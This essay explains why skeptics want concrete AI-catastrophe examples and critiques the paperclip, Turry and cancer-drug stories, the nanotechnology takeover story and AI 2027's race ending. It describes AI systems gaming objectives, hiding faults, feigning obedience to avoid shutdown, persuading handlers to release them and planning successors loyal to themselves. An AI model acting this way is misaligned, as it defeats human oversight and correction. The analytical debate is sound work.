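# Concrete examples of how superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, and why skeptics ask for them

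## What are skeptics asking for when they ask for an example?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers, including people who build the leading AI systems, think such a system could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Skeptics doubt that this risk is real enough, or near enough, to deserve priority. They often ask for a concrete example, meaning an account of the steps from an AI system's creation to the harm, including why people fail to stop it.

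The programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman often met this request in July 2017, when he planned to spend about a month finding out why mainstream machine-learning researchers and people worried about superintelligence disagreed so sharply. *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) listed some possible sources of the disagreement, such as whether existing methods would scale up to human-level AI and whether companies' ordinary wish for products that work would take care of the problem. The list didn't mention examples, but ten days later, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he reported that people who doubted the risk commonly wanted one, and that he had never seen one where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen". He quoted five, from an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips to a handwriting machine that poisons everyone, and found them all "kind of silly". He noted that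 other existential risks don't have this problem, since something like an asteroid strike is easy to imagine.

### The same question in 2026

The request came up again nine years later, before a far larger audience. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Both men added that today's models pose no threat of extinction, a qualification that IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported but many readers probably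 missed. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, which nobody can point to because it hasn't been built.

On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the risk. Victoria Derbyshire then asked him how a catastrophe would happen. He said there were so many ways that he didn't think it was worth speculating. She pressed him, asking "could you give me one example?" According to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), he then mentioned chaos caused just by talking to people, biological and computer viruses, and devastating cyberattacks. He named weapons but didn't say who or what would use them, or how the attackers would get past everyone trying to stop them.

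Other answers were similar. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* offered two broad paths, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it. The Chicago columnist Neil Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, put his question to Google's chatbot Gemini and got four categories of risk. When he reached a sentence in which the AI "neutralizes" human obstacles, he asked again how. A CNN wire story carried by Scripps News raised the question of how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026), that AI's development doesn't look so different from "Terminator", a comparison unlikely to have persuaded skeptics. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes him conceding that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios"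 and that he needs to work on it.

### The abstract argument

People who take the risk seriously mostly do so because of an argument that doesn't depend on any particular scenario. It rests on a few ideas that the press coverage tended to skip.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It does not require malice. A mild form is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but in a way its author did not want. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) mentions the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where an AI agent learned to go in circles instead of finishing the race.

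The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a very intelligent system would not necessarily notice that its goal was foolish and drop it. In his argument, intelligence is skill at achieving goals, and high intelligence can serve almost any goal, however arbitrary. Philosophers now call this the orthogonality thesis. It bears on an objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees a contradiction in the catastrophe scenario. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, the imagined AI is clever enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. If Bostrom is right, there is no contradiction, because the system can understand what people meant and still have no inclination to do it.

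An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as having resources or not being switched off. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it.

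Grace and Kovarik's group both break the argument into premises. Merged and shortened, it runs like this:

1. Developers build AI systems far more capable than people, and some of these systems pursue goals, because customers will pay for a system that can take an objective and work out the rest.
2. The goals come out wrong. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and training may leave a system with a different goal from the one its trainers were aiming at.
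3. A wrong goal, pursued hard enough, gives the system reasons to gather resources, to resist correction and to alter surroundings that people need in order to live.
4. Restrictions fail against a system this capable. It can act through people and organisations, build copies or tools, disable the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw.
5. People therefore reach a state in which they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems (this is what "loss of control" means), and extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects follows.

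Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave CNN a one-sentence example, which Scripps News carried. He said that if escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to preserve a habitat for humans, they will by default make the world unlivable for people.

The argument's logical form affects what an example can do. Kovarik and colleagues write their premises as A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The first three premises must all hold, but the fourth, which corresponds to step 4 above, needs only one of its four ways around a restriction. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the conclusion is true.

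Grace wrote her outline to look for holes in it, and she found many. The term "goal-directed" covers a range of systems that starts with thermostats. A system made of many if-then rules might tidy a house reliably without any tendency to look for strange new ways to do it, and step 3 depends on that tendency. Step 2 also has a gap, because imperfect goals may be close enough to human ones to do no great harm, and nobody knows how close is close enough. For each hole, she also describes what the world might look like if the hole is real. One of these sketches is also a concrete example, of superhuman AI turning out roughly fine. In it, AI systems direct traffic, try to make Walmart profitable and make strategic plans, but they never build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because they don't tend to behave that way.

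### What a complete example has to supply

The abstract argument can refer to "some wrong goal" and "some way round the restrictions" without specifying either. An example has to supply five details that the argument leaves out.

An example needs a source for the AI's goal, because a listener will want to know whether somebody gave the AI that goal or training produced it by accident. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill us all. In an ordinary case from Grace's outline, a company tells a system to maximise revenue, and the company does well until the system has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. People can also be the ones who intend harm. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A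 Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios by who means to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. A story in which a state uses obedient AI weapons requires no misalignment, so it won't persuade somebody whose doubts are about misalignment.

Next, the story has to explain how something like today's models could lead to a system that can outwit everyone. Coxon's explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A listener who thinks this process is slow, or doubts that it produces anything exceptional, will find the story unconvincing from this point.

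The system then has to gain power in the physical world, and I suspect more lay readers stop here than anywhere else.

CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary by a professor, objects that such scenarios confuse intelligence with power. However intelligent an AI is, its projects would still need planning permission, and courts and protesters could obstruct them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI claims, says that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they place the disaster. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses his point. An example that leaves out the steps between a clever program and a ruined planet is open to both objections.

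An example also has to name the harm. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon's thread and wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The information scientist Sebastian Benthall (2026) found that phrase grimly funny in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. A permanent loss of control over the future is a reasonable answer to what could be similarly bad, but a story that ends there needs different evidence from one that ends with everyone dead.

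Finally, skeptics ask why nobody would stop the catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical survey of popular objections, calls one of them "Checkpoints for Intervention", which holds that there will be moments on the way to disaster when people can step in. To answer it, a story has to explain why people miss each of those moments, or see it and fail to act. Soares imagines robots that can build factories and more robots, so that people pass the point of no return without noticing. That is at least the right kind of answer, though it assumes that many such robots already exist.

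### Four requests that sound alike

"How, exactly?" can be a request for any of four things, and an answer to one of them may do nothing for the rest.

Skeptics often just want a mechanism they can picture. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes chatbot users who cannot imagine a chatbot killing anyone, and a mother who texted her child to ask why a researcher would say such a thing. One story would satisfy them, provided it fills all five blanks without a step they find laughable. It doesn't have to be likely. Kaufman only needed to see how it might happen. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios for people who respond to warnings of extinction with "But how?". They also have a political reason for spelling such stories out. Preventive measures need some public support, but it can feel abnormal to be the one who raises these stories, even if everyone privately finds them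 sensible.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants something stricter than a believable story. She told CNN that scientific claims require falsifiability, "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The CNN piece contrasts claims of AI catastrophe with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which anyone can check by asking whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander. Andreessen goes further than Khlaaf. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument, he infers from the lack of testable hypotheses that the fear is unfounded speculation.

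Part of this demand is impossible to meet. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people should not empirically test the hypothesis that AI might cause extinction unless they are already confident that it is false. Waiting wouldn't settle much either. If we take Hubinger's estimate for the decade as exactly 10% and a skeptic's as 0.1%, then Hubinger gives a 90% chance that everyone is still alive in 2036, and the skeptic gives 99.9%. The ratio is about 1.11, so ten years of survival would barely move a neutral observer towards the skeptic.

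A formal model might be a safer way to test the claim, and Kovarik's group looked into what a useful one would need. A model in which an agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be uninformative, because harmful actions in the world aren't labelled. The model has to let the agent take almost anything apart, allow for an outcome that represents extinction, and include at least one of the ways to get around a restriction. For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to prove which strategies are near-optimal, and each added feature makes that harder. The group concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics, whether or not the risk is real. Andreessen's inference therefore doesn't follow, since a claim can be untestable for now and still true, but the group's conclusion is not a reason to believe the claim either.

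Khlaaf's demand is much fairer when it applies to the steps toward a catastrophe. Axios lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before people could lose control of it: long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure each of these, and somebody who predicts catastrophe can say in advance what the measurements should show by a given date. Those predictions could turn out to be wrong, so they would satisfy her far better than a more detailed scenario.

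Other skeptics want an example that identifies a decision somebody can still change. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon's post was vague and had no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. She wanted a project to shut down, a law to pass, or emails showing that leaders ignored a warning. These all concern how companies behave and would be just as useful to her without an extinction story, while even a flawless extinction story might not tell her whom to call. Her complaint is a little harsh on Coxon, who did float a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, according to IBTimes Australia. But a ban is a lot to ask for without a case that officials can check. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN, in a story that Scripps News carried, that "handwaving"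 is fine in conversation or debate, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

The fourth kind of asker wants something to refute. Arguments make progress this way, even if the request can sound hostile. Kaufman worried in 2017 that critics become much less willing to engage when every example has an obvious "but why wouldn't you just ..." opening. Something like that happened in 2026, when Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to a childish style of thinking. A critic who believes this has little reason to work through the premises.

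Benthall's two attempts to assess the risk, nine years apart, show how much easier it is to evaluate a warning that spells out its argument. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), he could dispute a specific step in Bostrom's argument. He argued that the scenario depends on an agent's ability to rapidly improve its predictions of its environment by modifying itself, and he rejected that possibility. In 2026 he tried to analyse the new warnings with a standard formula, R = H × E × V, where risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. He could easily identify the exposure, which was every human life from some point in the next decade onwards. But for the hazard he found only the word "AI", which gave him nothing to refute.

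To satisfy this kind of skeptic, a defender would have to state the argument's premises and commit to which ones the conclusion depends on. Without that commitment, refuting one story achieves little, because the defender can move to another of the "or" branches. Benthall used the better strategy of attacking a link that he thought the whole scenario depended on, but a defender can still avoid his objection. Grace's outline includes a slower route, in which AI systems never leap ahead overnight but gather power and resources more successfully than people do. Someone who relies on that route can accept Benthall's point about rapid self-improvement and keep the conclusion.

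## Why did the paperclip maximiser and other early examples fail to convince?

Most of the five examples that Kaufman found silly in 2017 come from writers who wanted to explain one step of the abstract argument. They chose simple or absurd goals to make that step easy to see, and left the other steps to the surrounding text. When people used the examples on their own to explain how exactly AI could cause a catastrophe, the missing steps were the first thing skeptics noticed.

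### Five examples and their gaps

The paperclip maximiser is the best known of the early examples. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no urge to free itself, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. The paperclips stand for any arbitrary goal, so the example illustrates the orthogonality thesis. Later, Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, so that it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't say what the mistake is.

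He gives each of the other steps a sentence or two. He thinks the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence could probably defeat any interference. He thinks it could also develop molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule), which nobody can yet do on anything like the scale he has in mind. He called his treatment a "cartoonish sketch", and Kaufman was pretty sure the paperclips weren't meant to be realistic.

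Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the example of an AI that calculates digits of pi in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that AI dystopias project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. Muehlhauser replied that it wouldn't need any lust for power. If its only goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, it would do best by turning all available resources into computers and getting rid of people, who might use nuclear bombs or rival AIs to stop it. The example illustrates step 3, on instrumental goals, well because pi never runs out of digits. But it doesn't explain who would build such a machine or how it would defeat an army. Muehlhauser briefly mentions two further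 objections, that the goal might have a limit and that the AI would realise nobody intended this, and refers readers to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. People who met the pi example in Kaufman's list didn't see those objections or the reference.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses a goal that people actually have, curing Parkinson's disease. Researchers ask an advanced system for a plan to find a cure. They would probably approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and probably reject one to spread robotic laboratories that experiment quickly but damage the biosphere. The example illustrates step 2, since nobody knows how to turn "cure Parkinson's without doing anything drastic" into a formal objective. But it stops before any disaster happens. The system only proposes plans, and the researchers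 read the bad one and disapprove, as a skeptic would expect.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, tried to explain fully how the harm would come about. In his example, a drug company gives its algorithms more and more autonomy because the staff can't keep up, and eventually assigns them the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. The algorithms produce a drug that prevents cancer, and after several years everyone takes it. Then a delayed toxin in the drug kills them all. This achieves the goal because dead people don't get cancer, and the algorithms included the helpful ingredient only to make the drug popular. The example mainly illustrates step 2 again, but it also explains why nobody intervenes, since the drug seems to be a great success until the toxin takes effect.

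The story depends on people being very careless. The only tests it mentions are "initial tests", so regulators and rival chemists apparently never work out what is in a drug that the whole world is taking. No real drug reaches everyone. The system also somehow learns to plan a deception lasting years, although the company has only used it to develop drugs. Wiblin called the example "highly simplified" and said the concern was about similar unintended consequences, not this one specifically.

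Tim Urban's story about a machine called Turry (Wait But Why, 2015) is the longest of the five. A 15-person start-up builds Turry to write marketing notes by hand, with instructions to write and test as many as it can and to keep improving. It gets better at improving itself, and then asks for more samples of casual English. Every AI company in the story has a rule against connecting self-learning systems to the internet. But competitors are close behind and an hour seems harmless, so the engineers connect Turry and disconnect it an hour later. A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death within a day, and Turry starts turning the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself.

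Urban supplies more than the other writers do. The goal has an obvious source, the engineers have a commercial reason for their bad decision, and they disconnect the machine, but too late. Their rule against internet access now looks optimistic, since today's commercial chatbots routinely search the web. But the story skips the month between the disconnection and the deaths, when a note-writing machine acquires the means to kill everyone. It also requires fifteen people to stumble on a method of self-improvement that leaves the rest of the world behind. Urban had been a skeptic himself, for the usual reasons that people could build in safeguards or cut the power. Right after the story, he lists the questions a reader will have, including how everyone died, and tries to answer them. But a reader who has just pictured mile-high stacks of marketing notes may not take the answers seriously.

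### Russell's general version

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, described the pattern behind these stories in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

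For example, a van company might use software to divide a ten-hour day between deliveries and safety checks. Each hour of driving produces four deliveries. The owner cares about deliveries and accidents but scores the software only on deliveries, so there are two variables (n = 2) and the score depends on one (k = 1). The table uses invented figures and expresses the average harm from accidents as a number of lost deliveries.

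| Hours driving | Hours of checks | Deliveries (the score) | Cost of accidents | Value to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The owner would do best with two hours of checks. The software counts only deliveries, so it chooses ten hours of driving and no checks, which is the worst row for the owner. It skips the checks only because each hour of them would mean four fewer deliveries.

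Russell wrote "often" and not "always" because an unscored variable is at risk only if changing it improves the score. In the example, checks fall to zero because they compete with driving for the same ten hours. The van's colour isn't in the score either, but the software leaves it alone because repainting gains nothing. Scheduling software can change very few things, but a far more capable system could change many more. The catastrophe argument depends on some of those being things that people can't live without.

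The wiki entry *Edge instantiation* applies Russell's point to a system that maximises the number of smiling faces. A given amount of material makes the most faces if each one is as small as possible, so the system produces enormous numbers of microscopic smiles. The entry argues that the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme one, far from the ordinary cases people had in mind, so the outcome isn't bad luck with an ambiguous instruction.

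An obvious remedy is to ask for less. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines that remedy with an AI that makes widgets. Working conventionally, it makes 10. Working efficiently, it makes 15. If it dominates the world's widget industry it makes 10,000, and if it takes over the world and devotes the universe to widgets it makes 10^60. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will be drawn to the takeover, but one that wants exactly 15 could apparently just run an efficient factory. Suppose, however, that its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

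−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average output and Var(v) is the variance, a measure of how much the output fluctuates. If the factory makes 15 widgets on average, the squared term is zero. The variance still drags the score down whenever random events disturb production. So the AI has a reason to build spare capacity, control its suppliers and, the post argues, remove any people who might get in the way.

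The argument is right about the direction of the incentive, but the incentive can be very small. Say the factory makes 14 or 16 widgets with equal probability. The variance is 1, so the expected score is −1. If the AI succeeded in seizing total control, it would make exactly 15 widgets and score 0, but if it failed, it would be shut down with no widgets and a score of −225. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 225, or about 0.4%. An AI that wanted unlimited widgets would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of making 10^60. A modest goal therefore offers real protection only if the AI's attempt might fail.

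### "Why would you build that?"

Nobody would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips without limit, so skeptics reasonably ask why anyone should worry about it. The usual reply is that sensible goals lead to the same trouble. Wiblin claims that almost any goal researchers have thought of giving a superintelligent machine would have unintended consequences. In the conclusion to his *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman describes a game people use to demonstrate this. One player says what an AI should optimise for, and the other shows how single-minded pursuit of it leads to a world nobody would want.

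The game shows that precise goals are hard to write, but not that an AI able to cure cancer would interpret "reduce cancer" so stupidly. Wiblin again answers with the orthogonality thesis, writing that the machine, like a heat-seeking missile, will do "exactly, and literally" what people programmed it to do. This describes a hand-written program better than it describes today's chatbots, which developers train on huge numbers of examples and which usually cope well with loosely worded requests. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests getting round bad wording by asking the superintelligence to work out what people really meant. That helps only if it is already motivated to do what they meant, so Bostrom puts most emphasis on its initial motivation.

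Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote the Parkinson's paper, has restated the paperclip idea so that it doesn't depend on anyone asking for paperclips. According to the wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer*, he first mentioned such a machine on a mailing list for futurists, and many people thought somebody had told it to make paperclips. Alignment researchers call that an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* replaces the paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask for. Bostrom's version fits either reading, because he blames a design mistake and doesn't mention anyone telling the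 AI to make paperclips.

This is a much better answer to "why would you build that?", since nobody meant to. But it needs some reason to think that training can go so wrong. Taylor and colleagues give a small example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell different types of bugs apart on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but it had learned to go by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because the laboratory had prepared different bugs on different days. The example shows that a system can learn the wrong thing while passing its tests. However, the classifier had no plans, and the example doesn't show that a superintelligence would acquire a single limitless goal instead of a mixture of roughly human ones.

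The restatement also dropped the story of a careless order that goes wrong, which had made the paperclip example popular because everyone understands it. Far fewer people have a view on how training shapes a machine's motives. Critics still mostly attack the careless-order version. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who wrote CNA's commentary in September 2026, describes the paperclip scenario as the perfect execution of badly specified objectives.

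### "Why wouldn't you just switch it off, or forbid it?"

The van software delivers 40 parcels tomorrow if it is running and none if it is off. If it understood that and could disable its off switch, doing so would raise its score, whether or not it feared death. Taylor and colleagues make the same argument about correction. Programmers who discover a faulty objective will want to repair it, and the system is unlikely to achieve its current objective if they do, so it has an incentive to hide the fault. Wiblin concludes that an intelligent system would appear fully obedient until it was certain that nobody could turn it off.

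Bostrom suggests that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, could persuade its handlers to release it. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cites is Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment, a role-play in which a person played the AI, so it is better evidence about people than about machines. Simple software can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Muehlhauser's example is the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital.

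These replies depend on how quickly the AI becomes capable, because it has to become good at hiding its aims before anyone catches it hiding them badly. If the jump to superintelligence takes days, as Bostrom thought possible, developers may never see a clumsy attempt. If it takes years, they probably will, and the skeptic's confidence in the off switch looks much more reasonable. A theory in which good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety is also unsatisfying. It may be true of a sufficiently capable deceiver, but a skeptic will want a way to tell whether a given system is one.

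Forbidding bad behaviour runs into Russell's problem again. The van owner could demand two hours of checks a day, and the software would schedule exactly two. But if the score still counts only deliveries, and the software can decide what happens during a check, it will choose whatever gets the vans back on the road soonest. The owner can forbid that too, but then has to anticipate the next loophole. Taylor and colleagues report that naïve attempts to write down such limits usually reward some other unintended behaviour. Two of their eight research topics are attempts to do better: penalties for large side effects, and systems that stop once they have achieved a goal reasonably well.

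Still, incomplete rules work well enough in most companies, because employees share most of the unwritten rules and no employee is clever enough to exploit every gap. A skeptic can reasonably expect incomplete rules to work for AI systems too, as long as those systems also share most of the unwritten rules and aren't clever enough to exploit every gap.

### Does the paperclip story confuse intelligence with power?

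Walsh's more basic objection is the one about planning permission, courts and protesters. He ranks the paperclip story as the second least likely of five scenarios. As a real-life test, he points to data centres, which he says are a bit like the paperclip factories and are meeting increasing public opposition.

The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) had made a similar objection in *The Myth Of AI*, the conversation that Muehlhauser was answering. He called fear of a machine takeover a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going". He also thought that in any such disaster the AI would matter little compared with the actuators, the physical devices that carry out its commands. Muehlhauser compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence.

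Muehlhauser has a point, since humans are not especially strong. But people took many thousands of years to turn intelligence into control of the planet, working in large groups with tools inherited from earlier generations. The comparison makes it plausible that a more intelligent species would end up in charge, but it is no reason to think that one machine could do so in a month.

The obstacles Walsh describes would arise only if the AI acted in the open. In the cancer drug example, nobody protests because everyone wants the drug, and in the Turry story, the AI acts without seeking planning permission. An AI that needed factories could work through a company that already had permits. Walsh's objection therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophe, but the paperclip, pi and Turry stories still don't explain how their AIs gain so much power.

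### What happened after Kaufman asked

Kaufman had asked whether anyone knew of better examples. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)*, Dai (2017) told readers of the forum LessWrong that he and Yudkowsky had both replied, and that Yudkowsky's reply might be of particular interest. Kaufman recommended Yudkowsky's reply and two other comments in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017).

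When Kaufman wrote up his conclusions that September, he used none of the five stories. To explain the problem, he used Russell's sentence about n variables and a comment by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked with OpenAI. Christiano worried that many things people care about are vague or take a very long time, so they are extremely hard to turn into precise objectives, and a sophisticated system can game any simple substitute. Those things may then not get done well, and people may find themselves in an increasingly complex world "driven by completely alien values". This version has no silly goal or sudden massacre, so most of the objections above don't apply to it, but it is also much vaguer about the harm. Kaufman came away unsure whether AI risk should be a high priority, and his main difficulty was still the disagreement he had set out to explain.

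Kaufman had complained about the cancer drug example to an acquaintance, who raised it with 80,000 Hours and reported back that they might replace it too. The organisation grew more worried about AI in the following years. Wiblin's profile had put the risk of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. Its 2022 successor, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the risk of an existential one at around 10%.

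More recently, 80,000 Hours adapted the takeover story of an AI called Sable from a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In its version, Sable is more like a scaled-up version of current language models. It reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. The organisation wanted to show that a dangerous scenario doesn't necessarily need a major breakthrough in how AI systems work, whereas the Turry story had relied on a small company getting very lucky.

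## How do the detailed takeover stories run, and what do they assume?

Sable belongs to a small group of takeover scenarios, stories in which AI systems seize decisive power from humans. Critics have argued most about Sable and two others, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky offered the nanotechnology story as the least that a superintelligence could do. The *AI 2027* team was trying to forecast, while Sable is meant as one illustration out of many possible ones. It helps to judge each story by its purpose, because a wrong date can discredit a forecast but hardly matter to an illustration.

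### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story

Yudkowsky has told versions of this story for well over ten years. The one people usually quote is a few sentences in a 2022 post about why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. An AI with internet access designs some biological molecules and orders them from companies that make molecules for customers. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The molecules form a tiny, crude factory that builds better machinery. That machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for microscopic machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

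Nearly all of the story is about how software could gain physical power. Yudkowsky assumes that the AI is clever enough and has no objection to killing people, because he argues for those points elsewhere. He calls the story a "lower-bound model". If a superintelligence could do at least this, any better plan it thought of would only make things worse for humans. So a skeptic can't rebut the story by replying that a real AI would probably do something else. But if diamondoid bacteria are impossible, or would take decades of experiments, the story doesn't set a lower bound.

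*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why the story needs such exotic machines. If an AI built ordinary robot factories, people could easily spot them and attack before they were finished. If it killed people slowly, they could fight back. It would also depend on human workers for electricity, so killing them would soon shut it down. Microscopic machines that run on sunlight and multiply within days would solve all these problems. The essay admits that they also make the story harder to believe, because many people think that nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the story needs both.

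Chemists doubted this kind of nanotechnology long before anyone connected it with AI. When the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines for molecular manufacturing, Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected that their "fingers" would be too fat for such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. Drexler replied in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells contain molecular machines that follow a program to assemble proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make. Physicists have since moved and bonded single atoms on very cold surfaces, and Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham has tried to extend such methods to diamond. Nobody has built a useful diamond machine this way, let alone one that copies itself.

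In his best reply, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately on ordinary hardware. That is a fair point against those critics, but AlphaFold 2 learned from a huge collection of protein shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring, and no such collection exists for diamondoid machines. An AI might have to do the measuring itself, and experiments take time however clever the AI is.

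The human helper is probably the easiest step to believe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told CNN that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, and that he could easily imagine a cleverer system tricking one of them into building something deadly. Xing, in the same story on Scripps News, doubted that the result would work. He compared building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right or the whole thing collapses. His point applies at least as much to a factory that nobody has ever built.

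The robotic infrastructure essay also attempts a version without nanotechnology or superintelligence. An AI takes over one country by ruling through human puppets, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks everyone else. The essay guesses that building the economy might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. This version is easier to believe physically, but a country full of new robot factories is hard to hide, which is the problem nanotechnology was meant to solve.

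### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by having governments build the factories themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". It wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, and first arrived at the race ending. It then added a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control.

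AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The scenario measures this speed-up with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, with a model called Agent-2, which China steals a month later. Agent-3 raises it to 10 by June, and Agent-4 to about 50 by September. The multiplier covers only improvements to algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

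OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training is meant to reward honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it rewards answers that merely look honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up caring about succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward. It sees its other rules much as a CEO sees red tape. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

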